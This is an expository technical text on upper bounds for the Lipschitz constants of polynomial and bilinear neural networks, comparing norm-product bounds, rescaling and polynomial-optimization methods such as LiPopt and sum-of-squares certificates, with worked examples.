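In an ordinary network, an activation function like ReLU has slope at most 1, so multiplying the norms of the linear layers is enough. A bilinear layer has no fixed slope, so we start from its Jacobian. By the product rule,

J(x) = P(diag(Wx)V + diag(Vx)W),

where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of u. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The norm of diag(Wx) is the largest absolute entry of Wx. On a ball of radius R, this is at most the length of Wx, which is at most R‖W‖. The same holds for V, which gives the crude bound

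L ≤ 2R‖P‖‖W‖‖V‖.

One of these steps gives away more than it needs to. Entry h of Wx is w_h·x, which is at most R times the length of row w_h, so there is no need to bring in the length of the whole vector Wx. If r_W and r_V are the lengths of the longest rows of W and V, then

L ≤ R‖P‖(r_W‖V‖ + r_V‖W‖).

No row of W has a norm larger than ‖W‖, so this bound is never worse than the crude one. For the squaring layer (Ax)⊙(Ax) on the unit ball, it equals 2σr, which is at most m^(1/4) times the true constant when there are m hidden units, but general bilinear layers have no such guarantee.

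The complete graph on 101 vertices has 5,050 edges, so its clique network has 5,050 hidden units. For each edge, let W select the lower-numbered vertex and V the higher-numbered one. Vertex 1 is the lower-numbered end of all 100 of its edges, so W maps the input (1, 0, …, 0) to a vector with 100 ones, whose length is 10. No unit input gives a longer vector, so ‖W‖ = 10. The same reasoning with vertex 101 gives ‖V‖ = 10. P is the identity, and every row of W and V has length 1. The crude bound is therefore 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, about 142 times the true constant, and the row-norm bound is 10 + 10 = 20, about 14 times the true constant.

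The choice of which endpoint goes into W was arbitrary, since x_i x_j = x_j x_i. If we assign the endpoints so that W and V each select every vertex 50 times, both norms fall to √50 and the two bounds fall to 100 and 14.1, though the layer computes the same function.

### The CCP and NCP bounds

Zhu and colleagues derived product bounds for polynomial networks of any degree. For a CCP model of degree k, on the cube of inputs between −1 and 1, the constant in ℓ∞ distance satisfies

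L ≤ k‖C‖∞‖U₁‖∞‖U₂‖∞ … ‖U_k‖∞.

Here ‖U‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of U. The proof is similar to the one for the bilinear layer. The derivative of a product of k factors has k terms, and term i is U_i multiplied by a diagonal matrix whose entries are the products of the other k − 1 factors. On the cube, no entry of U_j z exceeds ‖U_j‖∞ in absolute value, so each term has norm at most the product of all k norms. Adding the k terms and multiplying by ‖C‖∞ gives the bound.

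For the NCP model, where x_n = (A_n z) ⊙ (S_n x_{n−1}), the bound is

L ≤ k‖C‖∞ · ‖A₁‖∞‖S₁‖∞ … ‖A_k‖∞‖S_k‖∞,

with the largest absolute entry of s₁ in place of ‖S₁‖∞. The proof is by induction. Let π_n be the product of the norms up to stage n. No entry of x_n exceeds π_n, because each stage multiplies the largest possible entry by at most ‖A_n‖∞‖S_n‖∞. By the product rule, the Jacobian of stage n has one term that contains the Jacobian of stage n − 1 and one that contains x_{n−1}. If the earlier Jacobian has norm at most (n−1)π_{n−1}, the new one has norm at most

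‖A_n‖∞‖S_n‖∞((n−1)π_{n−1} + π_{n−1}) = nπ_n.

Zhu and colleagues prove the same bounds for every ℓ_p distance on the corresponding unit ball. In the Euclidean case with k = 2, the CCP bound is the crude bound above. In ℓ∞ distance there is no separate row-norm version, since ‖U‖∞ is already the largest row norm. Zhu and colleagues also show that the ℓ∞ norm of a convolutional layer is the largest sum of absolute kernel values for any one output channel, so we can compute it without writing out the layer's full matrix.

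For a clique network, all the norms are 1 and k = 2, so the bound is 2. The output x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁), whose absolute values add up to 2 at the corner (1, 1). The bound is therefore exact for every graph with at least one edge.

Nonnegative weights, like those in the small network of Alexandr and colleagues, make every slope largest at the corner where all inputs equal 1. At that corner, the slopes of an output of degree k add up to k times the output, so one forward pass on the all-ones input gives the exact Lipschitz constant. But in Euclidean distance, computing the constant is NP-hard even when all the weights are 0 or 1.

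When the weights have mixed signs, the same forward pass gives an upper bound if we first replace every weight by its absolute value. We run the new network on the all-ones input and multiply the largest output by k. The result is an upper bound because no coefficient of the original polynomial is larger in absolute value than the matching coefficient of the new one. It never exceeds the bound of Zhu and colleagues and can be well below it. For the bilinear layer with outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, in its original weights, the product of norms is 16, the absolute-value pass gives 8, and the true constant is 4.

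Zhu and colleagues use a closely related quantity when they bound how much a CCP model can overfit. For each hidden unit, they sum the absolute values in each of its k rows and multiply the k sums, then take the largest product over the hidden units. They prove that this maximum is at most the product of the separate matrix norms. In training they constrain the separate norms instead, because projecting the weights onto the set where the maximum stays below a limit is a hard nonconvex problem.

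### Worst directions that never meet

The Euclidean bound of 20 is loose because it combines worst cases that no single input can produce together. In the term r_W‖V‖, for example, ‖V‖ is 10 because a unit step in the direction of vertex 101 changes 100 hidden units at once. The layer multiplies these changes by the inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀. Any one of these inputs can equal 1, which is why r_W = 1, but on the unit ball their squares add up to at most 1. After the multiplication, the changes therefore have a combined length of at most 1, compared with the 10 used in the bound.

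Ordinary networks have a similar problem between consecutive layers. According to Scaman and Virmaux, the product of spectral norms is exact only if the activation layer turns the direction one matrix stretches most into the one the next matrix stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats this as a question of "spectral alignment". An activation layer can only multiply each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1, which limits how well it can align the two directions. For two random directions in a high-dimensional space, Scaman and Virmaux prove that the best choice of slopes achieves an alignment of only 1/π. If each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, the product bound for five linear layers is then about π⁴, or 97, times too high. They call this the best improvement one can hope for, since the singular directions of trained layers are not independent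 and the other singular values are not negligible.

Slopes in a polynomial network can also be negative. This doubles the best alignment of two random directions to 2/π, because a negative slope can flip the sign of a coordinate that a ReLU could only set to zero. The same calculation for five layers gives a factor of only about 6, so a method that adjusts for alignment but treats the slopes as independent gains much less on a polynomial network than on a ReLU network. To explain the gap in the clique network, we had to use the fact that all the slopes come from the same input.

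Scaman and Virmaux also measured how loose the product bound is for small ReLU networks with two inputs, where a grid search finds nearly the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, they were 19,248 and 17. Their own method, SeqLip, accounts for the alignment of each pair of neighboring layers and lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, which is still about 145 times the grid-search value.

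### Terms that cancel

Taking norms also removes signs. Suppose a bilinear layer has two identical, nonzero hidden units and its output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, but none of the three matrices has norm zero, so the product bound is positive and therefore infinitely loose.

The cubic CCP example (z₁+z₂)(z₁−z₂)z₁ has a product bound of 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 in ℓ∞ distance. Multiplying out leaves z₁³ − z₁z₂², because two terms cancel. The absolute coefficients of this expanded form sum to 2, and multiplying by the degree, 3, gives a bound of 6. The true constant is 4. The bound of 6 is still loose because the two terms in the z₁ derivative, 3z₁² − z₂², always have opposite signs and partly cancel.

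*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples for ordinary networks. One network sums d ReLU units with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. Changing only the biases can raise the constant to the order of d, while the product bound is d in both cases. Methods that ignore biases must give a bound that holds for the worst ones. Kuang and colleagues note that it is hard to calculate whether the biases make the units cancel or reinforce one another.

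For a single bilinear layer this calculation is easy. We absorb the biases into the weights and compute each output's symmetric coefficient matrix B_k. Units that cancel each other disappear from B_k. Depth limits this approach, because a second bilinear layer produces quartics, and a quartic in 784 pixels has about 16 billion coefficients of degree 4.

The coefficient matrices also give a better Euclidean bound for a layer without biases. Write out each B_k as one long row and stack these rows into a matrix. Its largest singular value is at least the spectral norm of the tensor, so 2R times that value is an upper bound on L. We don't need to store the long rows, because their inner products follow from those between the rows of W and V. Let

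G = ½[(WWᵀ)⊙(VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ)⊙(VWᵀ)].

Then L is at most 2R times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of PGPᵀ.

For the clique network on 101 vertices, the long rows are perpendicular and each has length √½, so the bound is 2√½ = 1.414, close to the true constant of 1.407. The bound can be much looser for other networks. For the single output ‖x‖² with 784 inputs, B is the identity matrix, and the bound on the unit ball is 2√784 = 56, whereas the true constant is 2. With n inputs, the bound is at most √n times the true constant, because the spectral norm of an n-by-n matrix is at least 1/√n of its Frobenius norm. Still, almost all of the looseness in the bound of 200 comes from bounding W, V and P separately.

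### Rescaling the weights

If we multiply row w_h by a and row v_h by 1/a, the hidden unit computes the same product, but the norms of W and V can change and make the product bound as large as we like. In the clique network, rescaling the edge between vertices 1 and 2 with a = 1,000 raises the norm of W from 10 to 1,000 and leaves the norm of V at 10. The crude bound becomes 20,000, and the row-norm bound becomes 11,000.

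Kuang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks. Multiplying the input weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product bound. We can rescale a bilinear unit more freely, multiplying w_h by any nonzero a and v_h by any nonzero b, if we divide column h of P by ab.

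We can also choose the rescaling that makes the bound smallest. In the layer with outputs x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, P doubles the second hidden unit. Moving a factor of √2 into each of that unit's rows makes P the identity and lowers the row-norm bound from 9.2 to 5.2.

| Layer, Euclidean distance, unit ball | Crude bound | Row-norm bound | Bound from coefficient matrices | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
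| Complete graph on 101 vertices, lower vertex in W | 200 | 20 | 1.414 | 1.407 |
| Same function, endpoints balanced | 100 | 14.1 | 1.414 | 1.407 |
| Same function, one unit rescaled by 1,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 1.414 | 1.407 |
| (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂), original weights | 10.5 | 9.2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Same function, rescaled | 6.8 | 5.2 | 2.83 | 2 |

The bound from the coefficient matrices stays the same within each group of rows because it depends only on the function. The exact constant also depends only on the function, so any bound that changes under rescaling must be loose for some weights.

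Kuang and colleagues tested how much rescaling helps. They trained a ReLU network with three layers of weights and 100 units per hidden layer on handwritten digits, and its product bound was 26.78. Using a standard optimizer to search for the best scale for each hidden unit lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming, took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to reach 17.88. Rescaling achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. When they trained the network with an adaptive optimizer, the difference between the two methods almost disappeared. All three numbers are upper bounds, so they don't show how far 17.88 is from the true constant.

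Semidefinite programming's advantage here depends on ReLU's slopes all being nonnegative. Kuang and colleagues explain this with the difference σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, the best bound on the Lipschitz constant is 3 + 2 = 5 if the slope of σ can be anything from −1 to 1. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, the slopes of the two terms can't have the same sign, so the bound falls to 3. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* likewise attributes the looseness of the product bound to ignoring this restriction on the slope.

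A squaring unit without a bias does not offer the same advantage. If its input ranges from −B to B, the slope of t² ranges from −2B to 2B. With a symmetric range like this, the term that couples a unit's input to its output vanishes from the inequalities that Kuang and colleagues give for ECLipsE, leaving only a search for the best diagonal rescaling. This kind of semidefinite program therefore cannot improve on a well-rescaled product bound for squaring layers without biases. Biases can restore the advantage by making the slope range asymmetric. For example, (x+3)² has slopes between 4 and 8 when x is between −1 and 1.

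A related kind of looseness arises between layers. If one layer ends with the matrix diag(1000, 1) and the next begins with diag(0.001, 1), their product is the identity, but the product of their norms is 1,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that when the product of several square matrices is the identity, the product bound equals the true constant of 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. Between bilinear layers, this looseness is easy to fix by multiplying the P of one layer into the W and V of the next before taking norms.

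### What depth does

Suppose we know the exact constant of every layer. Let each of L quadratic layers have no biases, and let c be the length of its longest output for a unit input. (L is the number of layers in this calculation.) On a ball of radius R, the first layer has Lipschitz constant 2cR, and its outputs have length at most cR². The second layer therefore has constant 2c·cR² = 2(cR)² on the inputs that can reach it. The third has constant 2(cR)⁴, and the exponent keeps doubling. Multiplying all L constants gives

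2^L (cR)^(2^L − 1).

For ten layers with c = 1.1 and R = 1, this bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁵. By comparison, ten ordinary layers with Lipschitz constant 1.1 have a composed bound of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

The bound is this large because the degree is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An NCP model with ten stages has degree 10, and if ‖C‖∞ = 1 and each ‖A_i‖∞‖S_i‖∞ is 1.1, its bound is 10 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 26. An NCP model of degree 1,024 with the same norms would again have a bound of about 10⁴⁵.

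Some networks have a constant this large. If every layer computes 1.1(x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂), every input of length 1 gives an output of length 1.1, so each layer receives a worst-case input from the one before and the composed bound is exact. If every layer instead computes (0.5x₂², 1.1x₁²), the longest output for a unit input also has length 1.1, so the composed bound, like any bound that uses only the layer norms, is the same for both networks. But that longest output points along the second axis, and the next layer multiplies the square of the second coordinate by only 0.5. The true constant of the ten-layer network is about 4 × 10⁻⁷².

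Errors in the layer norms compound in the same way. If we overestimate c by a factor of γ in every layer, the final bound is too high by a factor of γ^(2^L − 1). With a factor of 14, as in the row-norm bound for the clique network, the final bound for three layers is about 100 million times too high. In an ordinary three-layer network, the same errors would make it 14³, or about 2,700, times too high. Tightening the bound for each layer therefore helps much more in a polynomial network than in an ordinary one.

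The composed bound is also very sensitive to cR. For ten layers, it is 1,024 at cR = 1 but about 10⁻⁴⁴ at cR = 0.9, which is so small that the network's output barely depends on its input. A deep stack of purely quadratic layers therefore needs norms very close to the threshold to have both a useful product bound and a useful output.

Composed bounds also become very large in ordinary deep networks. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with 145 million parameters while constraining their weight norms. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an unconstrained baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues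 conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. Its activations on this text did not grow as much as the bound allows, though this does not prove that the true constant is small.

### Training under the product bound

The looseness of a product bound depends on the weights, so training can change it. Kuang and colleagues add the product bound, multiplied by a penalty coefficient, to the training loss. Every 200 steps they raise the coefficient if the bound is above its target and lower it if the bound is below. Large networks can usually represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so the optimizer can often lower the bound without changing the function much.

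They combined this with a new activation layer, which replaces each number t with the pair cos t and sin t. The slopes of this pair are −sin t and cos t, whose squares add up to 1, so the layer never shrinks a small change in its input. On handwritten digits, they compared the method with four architectures that guarantee their Lipschitz bound through semidefinite constraints. The product-bound method reached the lowest training loss at seven of ten target bounds between 10 and 100. At a target of 100, its loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, the best of the four there. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the advantage was in fitting the training data under the constraint.

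Polynomial networks can't copy this activation layer. If the squares of several real polynomials add up to 1 everywhere, the polynomials are all constant, because the leading terms of their squares can't cancel. So if the squared derivatives of several one-variable polynomials add up to 1 everywhere, each polynomial has degree at most 1.

The results for ReLU networks trained with the same penalty are a better guide to what might carry over. At a target of 10, the training loss of such a network was about 7.5 times higher than Sandwich's, but at the three loosest targets it did slightly better than Sandwich. The penalty alone was less helpful for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. ReLU autoencoders of every size reconstructed the training images no better than principal component analysis, a linear method. Autoencoders with cosines and sines had 12% to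 24% lower error than principal component analysis.

These experiments did not include polynomial networks, but Zhu and colleagues trained CCP and NCP models with a limit on the norm of each matrix, which made the models more accurate under attack. A penalty on the product of the norms instead lets the optimizer shrink some matrices more than others. For a bilinear layer, the bound from the coefficient matrices could serve as the penalty, since it has a gradient almost everywhere and rescaling does not change it.

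Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds might not be the tightest and call tighter methods for polynomial networks a promising direction. Three years later, *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply vectors entry by entry, still listed as an open question whether tighter Lipschitz bounds could lead to new ways to regularize these networks.

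## How do polynomial-optimization estimators bound the constant, and how tight are they?

Polynomial-optimization estimators write the Lipschitz constant as the maximum of a polynomial and then prove an upper bound on that maximum. On a pruned classifier of handwritten digits, one such method from 2020, LiPopt, gave a bound within 5% of the constant, while the product of layer norms was about eight times too high. These estimators were designed for ordinary networks, but in principle they suit polynomial networks better, because nothing has to be approximated before the optimization starts. However, nobody seems to have published such an estimator for polynomial networks, and the general-purpose optimization programs are far too large for 784 inputs.

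### LiPopt

For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices of activation slopes in between. Latorre and colleagues take its inner product with a direction t of norm at most 1, which gives

tᵀW₁ᵀ diag(s₁) W₂ᵀ diag(s₂) … W_dᵀ.

They call this the norm-gradient polynomial. It is a polynomial in t and the slopes s, but the slopes depend on the input x in a complicated way. LiPopt ignores that dependence and lets every slope take any value between 0 and 1, the range for activations such as softplus. This cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound.

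A network with one input shows how this step can loosen the bound. Let f(x) = σ(3x) − σ(2x+1), where σ is ReLU. The slope of f is 3s₁ − 2s₂, and the largest value for free s₁ and s₂ is 3, at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. No input produces those slopes, because 2x+1 is positive whenever 3x is. The slope of f is always 0, −2 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 2.

The relaxed problem is still NP-hard in general, so LiPopt looks for a proof that some number λ is an upper bound. On the cube where every variable lies between 0 and 1, any product of factors s_j and 1 − s_j is nonnegative. If λ minus the polynomial is a sum of such products with nonnegative coefficients, λ must be an upper bound. In the example,

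3 − (3s₁ − 2s₂) = 3(1 − s₁) + 2s₂

proves the bound of 3. Jean-Louis Krivine showed in 1964 that a certificate of this kind exists for every λ strictly above the maximum, though it may need products of high degree.

Finding the best certificate of a given degree is a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are λ and the coefficients of the products, and the equations match the coefficients of each monomial on both sides. Raising the degree gives a hierarchy of larger programs whose bounds decrease to the maximum of the relaxed problem. In the example that maximum is 3, so the bounds never reach 2.

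The degree must be at least the network's depth, because the norm-gradient polynomial has that degree. With 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, there are about 1.6 million products at degree 2 and over 900 million at degree 3.

Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by using sparsity. They form one group of variables for each unit in the last hidden layer, containing that unit's slope and the variables of all units and inputs with a path to it. The certificate then uses only products whose variables all belong to one group. If the largest of m groups has s variables, a certificate of degree k needs on the order of m·s^k products. This helps most when each unit has few incoming connections, as in convolutional or pruned networks. For some sparse networks the groups overlap in a way that breaks the convergence theorem, but every certificate found is still a valid proof.

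### How tight the bounds were on ordinary networks

Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, after removing 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy. They estimated the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8, measuring input distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Sampling gradients gave a lower bound of 84.2. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4, so the true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3. The product of the layer norms gave an upper bound of 691.5.

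Shor's relaxation gave a bound of 98.8. This method replaces every product of two variables with an entry of a matrix and requires that matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem a semidefinite program. On random networks, LiPopt was competitive with Shor's relaxation at its lowest degree and better at one degree higher in every configuration tested.

Pruning was essential to this result. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, ran LiPopt on fully connected networks, where it gave looser bounds or ran out of memory. Their own method, HR-2, keeps the link between a ReLU unit's input z and its slope s through two polynomial conditions:

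s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0.

The slope must then be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In the example above, these conditions lower the maximum from 3 to the true value of 2. They don't determine the slope at z = 0, so the maximum can still be too high when several units switch at the same input. For σ(3x) − σ(2x), the program can set s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0 at x = 0 and return 3, although this function equals σ(x) and has Lipschitz constant 1.

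HR-2 bounds the maximum with sums of squares instead of Krivine's products. The full hierarchy, introduced by Jean Lasserre in 2001, constrains a matrix whose entries are averages of monomials of degree up to 2r in all the variables, where r is the order of the program. HR-2 reduces the computation by applying order 1 to all the variables together and order 2 only to small groups, such as one unit's input and its slope.

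| Network (inputs, then hidden layers) | Sampled lower bound | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784–300–100, 95% pruned | 84.2 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 98.8 (Shor) |
| Random, 80–80, sparse | 1.05 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.45 (HR-2) |
| Random, 80–80, fully connected | 1.86 | 4.68 | out of memory | 2.68 (HR-2) |
| Random, 40–40–10, sparse | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.50 (HR-1) |
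| Random, 40–40–10, fully connected | 0.62 | 3.57 | out of memory | 2.05 (HR-1) |
| Digits, 784–500, fully connected | 9.69 | out of memory | not run | 14.56 (HR-2) |

On the fully connected network with 80 inputs, HR-2 was about seven times as fast as LiPopt at degree 3, and its bound was much lower. For the digit classifier with 500 hidden units, Shor's relaxation gave a bound of 17.85 and HR-2 gave 14.56. Chen and colleagues list solver times of 2,869 for Shor's relaxation and 12,246 for HR-2, presumably in seconds, which would be 48 minutes and 3.4 hours on their laptop.

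The gaps are wider for the networks with two hidden layers. For these, Chen and colleagues used HR-1, a version of their method that relies on order 1. Its bound for the fully connected network was 3.3 times the sampled value, though some of that gap may come from the sampling.

Both methods can also bound local constants. LiPopt first calculates the range of each unit's input near the chosen point, then uses it to narrow the allowed range of slopes. On the 500-unit classifier, HR-2's bound fell from 14.56 to 12.70 when Chen and colleagues restricted the inputs to within 0.1 of a point.

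### For polynomial networks the program is exact

In a polynomial network the slopes are themselves polynomials in x, so there is no need to replace them with free variables. In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant on a ball is exactly the maximum of

u·J(x)t

over inputs x in the ball and unit vectors t and u. This is a polynomial, and so are the constraints. As the order grows, Lasserre's hierarchy therefore converges to the true constant itself. The convergence theorem requires a bounded set of inputs described by polynomial inequalities, and balls and cubes satisfy this. Chen and colleagues add that for generic problems the hierarchy reaches the exact maximum after finitely many steps.

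Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the existing estimators, including LiPopt, "would require a non-trivial adaptation to work with Polynomial Nets". As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an adaptation. Alexandr and colleagues verify polynomial networks by algebraic methods, but they compute the distance to the decision boundary rather than a Lipschitz constant.

For a single quadratic output, the adaptation is straightforward. Take the quadratic form with matrix B = [3, 1; 1, −2], whose constant in ℓ∞ distance on the cube is 10. The polynomial to maximize is

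p = 6t₁x₁ + 2t₁x₂ + 2t₂x₁ − 4t₂x₂,

with all four variables between −1 and 1. Krivine's factors are now 1 + x and 1 − x for each variable. At degree 2 the best certificate bounds each term separately and gives 6 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 14. The same happens for every quadratic output without biases, where degree 2 just adds up the absolute values of the coefficients.

At degree 3 we can use products of three factors. For instance, half of (1+x₁)(1+x₂)(1−t₁) + (1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1+t₁) equals 1 + x₁x₂ − t₁x₁ − t₁x₂, which is therefore nonnegative on the cube. With expressions of this kind,

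10 − p = 2(1 + x₁x₂ − t₁x₁ − t₁x₂) + 4(1 − t₁x₁) + 2(1 − x₁x₂ − t₂x₁ + t₂x₂) + 2(1 + t₂x₂).

Every bracket is nonnegative, so 10 is an upper bound. It is also the exact constant. Shor's relaxation gives 10.8 for the same layer. The linear program can give a tighter bound because the maximum lies at a corner of the cube. If the maximum lies only in the interior, the bound from a Krivine certificate can approach it but never reach it, since all the products are strictly positive there. Sums of squares do not have this limitation.

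Deeper networks need a different formulation, because writing out the polynomial takes too many coefficients. We can give each hidden unit two variables, its value y and its rate of change v when the input moves in direction t. If a squaring unit multiplies the previous layer by weights w, then

y = (w·y′)² and v = 2(w·y′)(w·v′),

where y′ and v′ belong to the previous layer. These equations are quadratic however deep the network is, and the quantity to maximize is linear in the last layer's v. Latorre and colleagues similarly turn their cubic problem for two hidden layers into a quadratic one by adding a variable for each product of slopes.

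For a network with 784 inputs and three squaring layers of 100 units each, the order-1 matrix in this formulation has 2,069 rows, which current solvers can handle. The program also needs a bound on every hidden unit's value, because otherwise the program's maximum may be infinite. It is unknown how tight the resulting bound would be on a trained network.

### Certificates for the clique network

The Lipschitz constant of a clique network on the unit ball is twice the length of its longest output for a unit input, so we can prove an upper bound by finding a small number c such that

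c‖x‖⁴ − Σ x_i²x_j²

is a sum of squares, where the sum runs over the edges. Then L ≤ 2√c.

For the complete graph on n vertices, let c = ½(1 − 1/n). Expanding both sides confirms that

c‖x‖⁴ − Σ x_i²x_j² = (1/2n) Σ (x_i² − x_j²)²,

where both sums run over all pairs of vertices. The bound is L ≤ √(2(1 − 1/n)), which is the exact constant. For the triangle the certificate consists of three squares with coefficient 1/6. For 101 vertices it has 5,050 squares and proves that L ≤ 1.407, whereas the crude product bound was 200.

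The 5-cycle, a ring of five vertices, is the smallest graph on which this fails. It has no triangle, so L = 1 and the right value of c is ¼. However, the smallest c for which the expression is a sum of squares is ½(1 − 1/√5), or about 0.276. If we number the vertices around the ring and let θ_j be 144 degrees times j, the certificate is

0.276(Σ x_j² cos θ_j)² + 0.276(Σ x_j² sin θ_j)² + 0.382 Σ x_i²x_j²,

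where the last sum runs over the five pairs of vertices without an edge. This gives L ≤ 1.051, about 5% too high.

Reading the same semidefinite program as a search over lists of averages shows where the 5% comes from. The optimal list for the 5-cycle gives x_i²x_j² an average of 0.0553 on each edge and 0 on each pair without an edge. This list passes the matrix test, and its five edges add up to 0.276. But no random input has these averages, because if x_i²x_j² averages 0 on every pair without an edge, only two neighboring entries of x can be nonzero at once, and the squared output is at most ¼. Higher-order programs include averages of higher-degree monomials, which expose the inconsistency.

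For the 5-cycle, one more step is enough. Multiplying the expression by ‖x‖² doesn't change its sign but gives more room for squares. With c = ¼,

‖x‖²(¼‖x‖⁴ − Σ x_i²x_j²) = ¼ Σ x_i²(x_i² − x_{i−1}² − x_{i+1}² + x_{i−2}² + x_{i+2}²)² + Σ x_i²x_{i+2}²x_{i+3}²,

with the indices going around the ring. Every term on the right is a square, so L ≤ 1, which is exact.

For a general graph, the lowest level gives the bound √(2(1 − 1/θ)), where θ is a variant of a graph parameter László Lovász introduced in 1979. θ lies between the size of the largest clique and the smallest number of colors needed to give neighboring vertices different colors. The bound is exact when these two numbers are equal, as they are for complete graphs and bipartite graphs. For the 5-cycle, the two numbers are 2 and 3, and θ is √5.

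The error at the lowest level can exceed 5%. The Higman–Sims graph has 100 vertices, each with 22 neighbors, and no triangles. Its network has L = 1, but the lowest level gives 1.21. For clique networks the bound is always below √2, but other bilinear layers have no such limit.

### The size of the programs

Order r of Lasserre's hierarchy uses a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree at most r in the n inputs, which gives (n+r)!/(n! r!) rows. The 5-cycle needs 21 rows at order 2 and 56 at order 3. A layer with 784 inputs needs 308,505 rows at order 2, and storing one copy of that matrix in double precision takes about 760 gigabytes. Order 3 needs 81 million rows.

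Symmetry can make these programs much smaller. For example, changing the sign of any input to a clique network leaves the length of its output unchanged, so the matrix splits into separate blocks. For 784 vertices, the lowest level then needs only one matrix with 784 rows, plus a nonnegative number for each pair of vertices. Dense trained layers do not have this symmetry.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) describes general methods that exploit symmetry and sparsity, including one that handles power-grid problems with tens of thousands of variables. These methods need either polynomials with few terms or groups of variables that interact little, but in a fully connected layer every hidden unit depends on every pixel. The Euclidean ball adds a further difficulty because its constraint, ‖x‖² ≤ 1, involves all the inputs. The constraints of a cube involve one input each,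 so they preserve any sparsity the network has.

For a single quadratic output in ℓ∞ distance, order 1 guarantees a bound at most 1.79 times the true constant, using a matrix with only 1,569 rows for 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues used a laptop to handle a fully connected classifier that needs a matrix of more than 2,000 rows at order 1, so it is realistic to bound the margin between two digits for a one-layer bilinear classifier.

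Low rank can help when we bound all ten scores together in Euclidean distance. A classifier that keeps ten eigenvectors per digit depends on at most 100 input directions, so the order-2 matrix needs 5,151 rows instead of 308,505. The program still has about 4.6 million unknown averages, which is too many for standard solvers unless they exploit further structure.

High-order relaxations are impractical at this size. For squaring layers, Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026) prove in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* that certificates of degree about √n/ε estimate the 2→4 norm within a relative error of ε. For n = 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, the degree is about 280 even if the unspecified constant is 1.

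### Linear programs lose more on the sphere

LiPopt uses linear programs because they take less computation to solve than semidefinite programs of similar size. *Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere for Linear Programming Relaxation* (Ghosh, November 2026) proves a limit on how well linear programs can do in Euclidean distance. The theorem covers programs that use any fixed list of at most n^(Cq) valid polynomial inequalities on the sphere, each of degree at most q, for some constant C. Krivine's products of 1 + x_i and 1 − x_i are one such list.

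Ghosh draws a random polynomial of even degree d from the spherical harmonics, the homogeneous polynomials whose second derivatives ∂²/∂x_i² add up to zero. With high probability, the linear program's bound exceeds the true maximum by a factor of at least about

(n/q)^((d−1)/2) / √(q log n).

Sums of squares of the same degree q have a worst-case factor of about (n/q)^(d/2−1). On these random polynomials, the linear bound is therefore at least about √n/(q√(log n)) times the semidefinite bound. For a fixed q, this ratio grows almost as fast as √n.

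The gap between linear-programming and sum-of-squares bounds appears even for quadratics. The maximum of |xᵀBx| on the unit sphere is the largest absolute eigenvalue of B, and a sum-of-squares certificate proves it exactly. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of B, then λI − B has no negative eigenvalues, so λ‖x‖² − xᵀBx is a sum of squares. A linear program with a fixed list of inequalities gives a bound above the true maximum on a random B.

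The proof constructs a false list of averages that satisfies every inequality in the linear program. Ghosh starts with the uniform average over the sphere and reweights it by 1 + αF(x), where F is built from the random polynomial and tends to be large where that polynomial is large in absolute value. The weight may be negative, so this is not a probability distribution. But the program's inequalities were chosen independently of the polynomial, so they have little correlation with F, and the false averages satisfy them all. A semidefinite program, by contrast, requires every square to have a nonnegative average, including squares chosen to depend on the polynomial.

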